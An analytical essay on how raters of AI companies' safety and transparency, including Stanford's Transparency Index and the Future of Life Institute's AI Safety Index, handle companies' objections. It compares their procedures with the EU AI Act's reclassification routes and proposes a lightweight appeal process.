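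The reply round makes it harder to read the ranking as a measure of the companies' habits. Google scored 41, Amazon 39 and OpenAI 35, and the gaps between them are smaller than the median gain of nine points from the reply round, so their order may reflect how many hours each company's staff spent on the reply. Anthropic wrote no report but answered the draft in detail, and scored higher than all three.

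The team treated companies that did not take part differently. Microsoft and Nvidia declined and got no score. Mistral also sent no report, but the team scored it anyway because it wanted a European company in the index, and Mistral got 18. The companies that declined gave reasons such as being too busy or not regarding themselves as AI developers. A small company might well be too busy, and Mistral could reasonably ask why it was scored without a report when Microsoft was not.

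### Raters that don't send drafts

The Future of Life Institute collects information from companies for its AI Safety Index but doesn't ask them to check its work. For the July 2026 edition, it emailed a survey on 20 April. Five of the nine companies replied, and the institute published their answers in full. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June and sent the grading sheets to its reviewers the same day, which left no time for companies to read them first. Its description of the method includes no later stage for drafts or appeals. The institute's website lists an email address for feedback, corrections, collaboration proposals and general enquiries, but sets no deadline for an answer.

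A survey lets a company supply facts but not correct how the rater uses them. Google DeepMind answered the survey, and its sheet for current harms still contained the two doubtful averages from Stanford's benchmarks. If it had seen a draft, it could have quickly pointed out the average that was too low, but it would have had less reason to mention the one that looked too high.

SaferAI has announced no reply round or appeal for its ratings of safety frameworks, and Artificial Analysis has announced none for its Safety Index. SaferAI explains its ratings in enough detail that a company can easily write a precise complaint. Artificial Analysis may still add a reply round or appeal, since its index is new. A fixed draft period would suit the index badly because Artificial Analysis adds new models to the ranking as they appear.

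### Mistral's objection

Mistral was the only company to object publicly and in any detail to its grade in the July index. It told Axios that the institute's approach penalises open-source efforts such as its own. It said that businesses that download its models decide how to deploy them and can add the safety controls they need. It also argued that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe.

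The argument is strongest against the indicator on whether a developer stops customers from removing a model's safeguards by training it further. A company that gives away its model's weights can hardly prevent that. But the same area of the index includes scores on safety benchmarks, and Z.ai and Alibaba, which also release open models, each got a C- there while Mistral got an F. Other parts of Mistral's grade have nothing to do with open release. The institute's main advice was to publish a safety framework and explain who is responsible for safety, and Mistral could do both without changing how it distributes its models.

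Mistral's record on openness is also mixed. Its flagship model in the 2025 Transparency Index, Medium 3, was closed. Open developers scored higher on average than closed ones in that index, so a rater can reward openness. Mistral's score still fell from 55 to 18 in a year.

According to eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*, an AFP story, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said it had "reached out many, many times" and that Mistral had not responded to the survey. This is a fair reply to a complaint about missing evidence, but it doesn't address the complaint that the criteria suit closed models better, which Mistral could have made even if it had answered every survey question. The institute could have settled much of the dispute by saying which indicators it thinks an open developer can't meet, and whether its reviewers allowed for that.

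### Who is doing the rating

A company that complains to a rater wants to know whether the person reviewing the complaint has a conflict of interest. Raters of AI companies have few obvious financial conflicts, but the field is small, and people in it often work with the companies they assess.

SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati technology company, with the safety framework that it later rated. G42 did well, and was the only company besides Anthropic that OpenAI didn't beat on all four dimensions. This is probably because advice from people who know what a good framework contains produces a better framework, though favouritism is also possible. Readers can check the published reasons for all 65 of G42's marks, but a rival is still entitled to ask why the same organisation both advised G42 and rated it. SaferAI could have an outsider mark any framework that it has advised on.

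Kevin Klyman, who shares first authorship of the 2025 Transparency Index with three colleagues, joined Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues say that the team had finished all the scores by then and that another member reviewed his contributions. Their timeline puts the final scoring between September and December, so it would have helped to date the last change to Google's score. Hiring talks also usually start well before the job does. The Stanford centre and institute that house the index have partnerships with Google and IBM. IBM came first with 95, but Google's 41 was average, and anyone can read the evidence for IBM's points.

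The authors disclose all of this, along with more distant ties such as old internships. They also thank the people at each company who dealt with the index. One of the two people thanked for xAI is Dan Hendrycks, who co-founded the Center for AI Safety, whose Risk Index rates xAI's models. These connections make it unwise to let the same small team make the final decision on a complaint, though none of them proves that a score is wrong.

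The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the subject it grades, which complicates its role as a grader. Fortune (2025) reported that it recruited public figures, including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, to sign a statement against work that could lead to superintelligence. One of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company endorsed that statement. If a reviewer weighted the ten equally, this indicator could move the area grade by up to 0.43 and the overall score by up to 0.07. The overall change would be more than three times the increase OpenAI seems to have needed for a C+. A company that is careful with its own models could still oppose the statement because it thinks a ban would be unenforceable.

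The institute chooses reviewers from outside its staff and says it picked people without conflicts of interest. Axios pointed out that several of them are prominent advocates who share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. Experts in AI risk tend to worry about it, so a panel without such views might know less. But a company that objects to the superintelligence indicator would need someone else to hear its complaint.

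### Users, rivals and people harmed

Only rated companies receive draft marks from the Transparency Index, but outsiders have some influence earlier, on the indicators. Before the 2025 edition, a board of five academics and other experts commented on the new indicators, and three outside researchers reviewed them. All were invited. In 2024, Bommasani and colleagues suggested that a later edition might take proposals for indicators from the wider community, which would let a consumer group or a rival take part.

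Companies already affect the rules through their conversations with the team. Partly because of these conversations, the team asks for only the five largest sources of each type of training data in the 2025 edition and generally awards a point when a company explains that a contract forbids disclosure, though it also made several other indicators stricter. But nobody spoke for users in these conversations, and the 2025 edition omits two earlier indicators that mattered to users: whether a developer disclosed any way for users to get redress for harm, and whether people could appeal after breaking its usage rules.

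A rival or a journalist can find mistakes without seeing a draft. Wan and colleagues give Anthropic 46 in one passage and 43 in another, and Meta 31 and 28. The published changes since 2024 fit the higher figures, so the lower ones are probably left over from an earlier version. Anyone can settle this by adding up the marks in the published reports, which is a good reason to publish them. For example, Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gives a zero for how the company acquires its data, quotes Mistral's statement that it doesn't "communicate on our training datasets", and explains the mark. A reader who knew where Mistral had described its data could write in and name the exact mark to change.

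People harmed by a model have the least chance of being heard. The institute added an indicator on serious incidents in July 2026, so a family's lawsuit against an AI company over a death may affect the company's grade, but only if the press covers the case and the institute's staff find the coverage. The family has no form for reporting what happened and no way to learn whether the reviewers gave it any weight.

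### A right to contest in European law

The nearest legal procedure is in Article 52 of the EU AI Act, which covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Developers of these models have extra duties, such as testing them and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This classification reflects how much damage a model could do, regardless of its developer's safety record, so it is not a safety score. But the Act does sort companies by a number, require the result to be published, and give companies two ways to object.

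Suppose Northmere trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks and can argue at the same time that the model is an exception, for instance because it turned out much less capable than others of its size. If Northmere doesn't supply convincing evidence, the Commission rejects the argument and the classification stands.

The other route covers models that the Commission designates on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, using criteria such as a model's abilities and number of users. Starting six months after the decision, the developer can ask the Commission to reassess the model, but must give objective and detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

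The second route therefore deals with changed circumstances. A company that thinks the original decision was a mistake has to go to the EU's General Court, normally within two months. A safety rater needs the same two channels, so that it can correct errors in a published grade immediately and leave improvements in the company's conduct for the next edition.

Article 52 has a weakness that raters could avoid. The Commission both designates the model and decides whether to reassess it, so a company can get an independent decision only by suing. The article also doesn't let anyone else object, so a competitor that thinks the Commission wrongly accepted Northmere's exception can't use it to reopen the case. Companies that build products on a model can complain to the Commission's AI Office that its developer is breaking the Act, but that complaint concerns the developer's conduct, not the Commission's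 classification of the model.

### Does anyone depend on the scores?

The case for a formal appeal would be much stronger if decisions depended on safety scores. There is no public sign yet that any law, insurer or government buyer bases decisions on them. European and American laws require some of the things that raters look for, such as published safety frameworks, but they don't use the raters' scores. eWeek warned its readers, many of whom buy technology for companies, that the AI Safety Index does not certify how safely a model performs in use.

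Some developers told Bommasani and colleagues that they took part in the 2024 Transparency Index because customers had asked how transparent their products were. The researchers also suggest that governments could use their buying power to demand more disclosure. A purchasing office that took this advice might require a minimum score. A reply by email would then no longer be enough, because a company could lose a contract over a rater's mistake. The rater would need to offer an appeal to someone independent, and the office would need a way to consider a bid while an appeal was open. Until scores are used this way, a quick check before publication and a prompt correction afterwards should be enough.

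### How the four scores compare

The table sets the procedures against the six parts of a good challenge.

| Part | Transparency Index | AI Safety Index | SaferAI's ratings | Artificial Analysis Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Indicators and draft marks | Indicators and a survey, no draft grades | Criteria and weights, no draft announced | Description of the tests, no draft announced |
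| Reasons | For every mark | Comments by reviewers, but no mark for each indicator | For every mark | For the choice of tests and harms |
| Evidence | Published with each mark | Published, except the reviewers' own grades | Quotations from the frameworks | Four of the five tests adapt public ones |
| Route | Reply round before publication | An email address | None announced | None announced |
| Independent decision | No, the team reviews its own marks | None | None | None |
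| Remedy | Team changes marks before publication | No promise | No promise | No promise |

The Transparency Index has the best reply and appeal procedures, and SaferAI could easily add a good reply round because it already publishes its reasons. No rater offers an independent decision on complaints. This is the most expensive part of an appeal procedure, but also the only one whose absence a company can't make up for by working harder on its complaint.

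### A procedure that a small rater could run

Raters could fill most of these gaps without copying a court. A workable procedure might look like this:

1. **Consult on the method.** The rater publishes its draft indicators and weights for a month and invites comments from anyone, including users and rivals. Complaints like Mistral's belong here, before the rater knows whom the method will favour.
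2. **Check the evidence.** It sends every company its own sheet on the same day and allows ten working days for corrections. It accepts only evidence from before the cut-off date.
3. **Answer the objections.** Somebody who didn't set the mark reads each objection and gives a short written answer. The rater publishes the draft mark, the final mark and the argument that changed it.
4. **Stay open after publication.** Anyone can report an error, including one in a company's favour. If the report names a specific mark and includes evidence, the rater labels that mark as disputed until it has answered.
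5. **Allow one appeal.** An outside expert decides cases that could change a grade or a rank, within a month. The expert can order the rater to apply its own method correctly but can't rewrite the method.
6. **Correct every copy.** The rater recalculates the score, records the change with a date, and tells the journalists and other raters who used the old figure.

The last step is harder than it seems. When AFP swapped Z.ai and DeepSeek in its July story, both eNCA and NDTV printed the mistake. The institute's own table was right, so a correction on its website would not have helped Z.ai.

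The procedure would add about three weeks if its steps, ten working days for companies and another week for answers, ran in sequence. The institute published its July index 34 days after closing the evidence, so with the added weeks the evidence would be almost two months old on publication. The institute could avoid most of that delay by sending the sheets to companies and reviewers on the same day, then giving the reviewers a list of corrections before they settle their grades. Artificial Analysis could publish a new model's result at once, mark it provisional for two weeks and let the developer object in that time.

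The staff workload looks manageable. If companies contested SaferAI's 780 marks as often as they contested the Transparency Index's in 2023, they would raise about 68 objections, which one person could answer in less than two weeks at an hour each. At the 2025 rate of updates, there would be nearly 150 objections, and almost four weeks of work is a serious burden for a small nonprofit. A rater could limit each company to its ten most important objections, which would also stop a company with a large legal department from winning by exhausting the staff.

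Lobbying is harder to control. In 2023, the Transparency Index team promised to keep its correspondence with companies private. That may have helped to get all ten to respond, but outsiders who see only the final mark can't tell whether a company got it through good arguments or persistence. Private pressure also changed China's rank in *Doing Business*. Publishing only the arguments that changed a mark is a reasonable compromise, because companies can still speak freely in meetings but know they will have to defend any gains in public. Step 4 gives rivals a reason to read those arguments closely.

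The outside expert would probably have to be a volunteer or someone from another rater. SaferAI would be a poor choice for appeals about safety frameworks in the AI Safety Index, since the index uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence there. A university researcher could do it if the rater sent only a few cases per edition, and limiting appeals to errors that could change a grade or rank should keep the number low. Raters shouldn't charge the company that appeals, because a reviewer whose income depends on appeals has a reason to encourage them. Raters could instead share a small fund from the foundations that already support this work, which could also pay for a company with ten employees to appeal on the same terms as Google.
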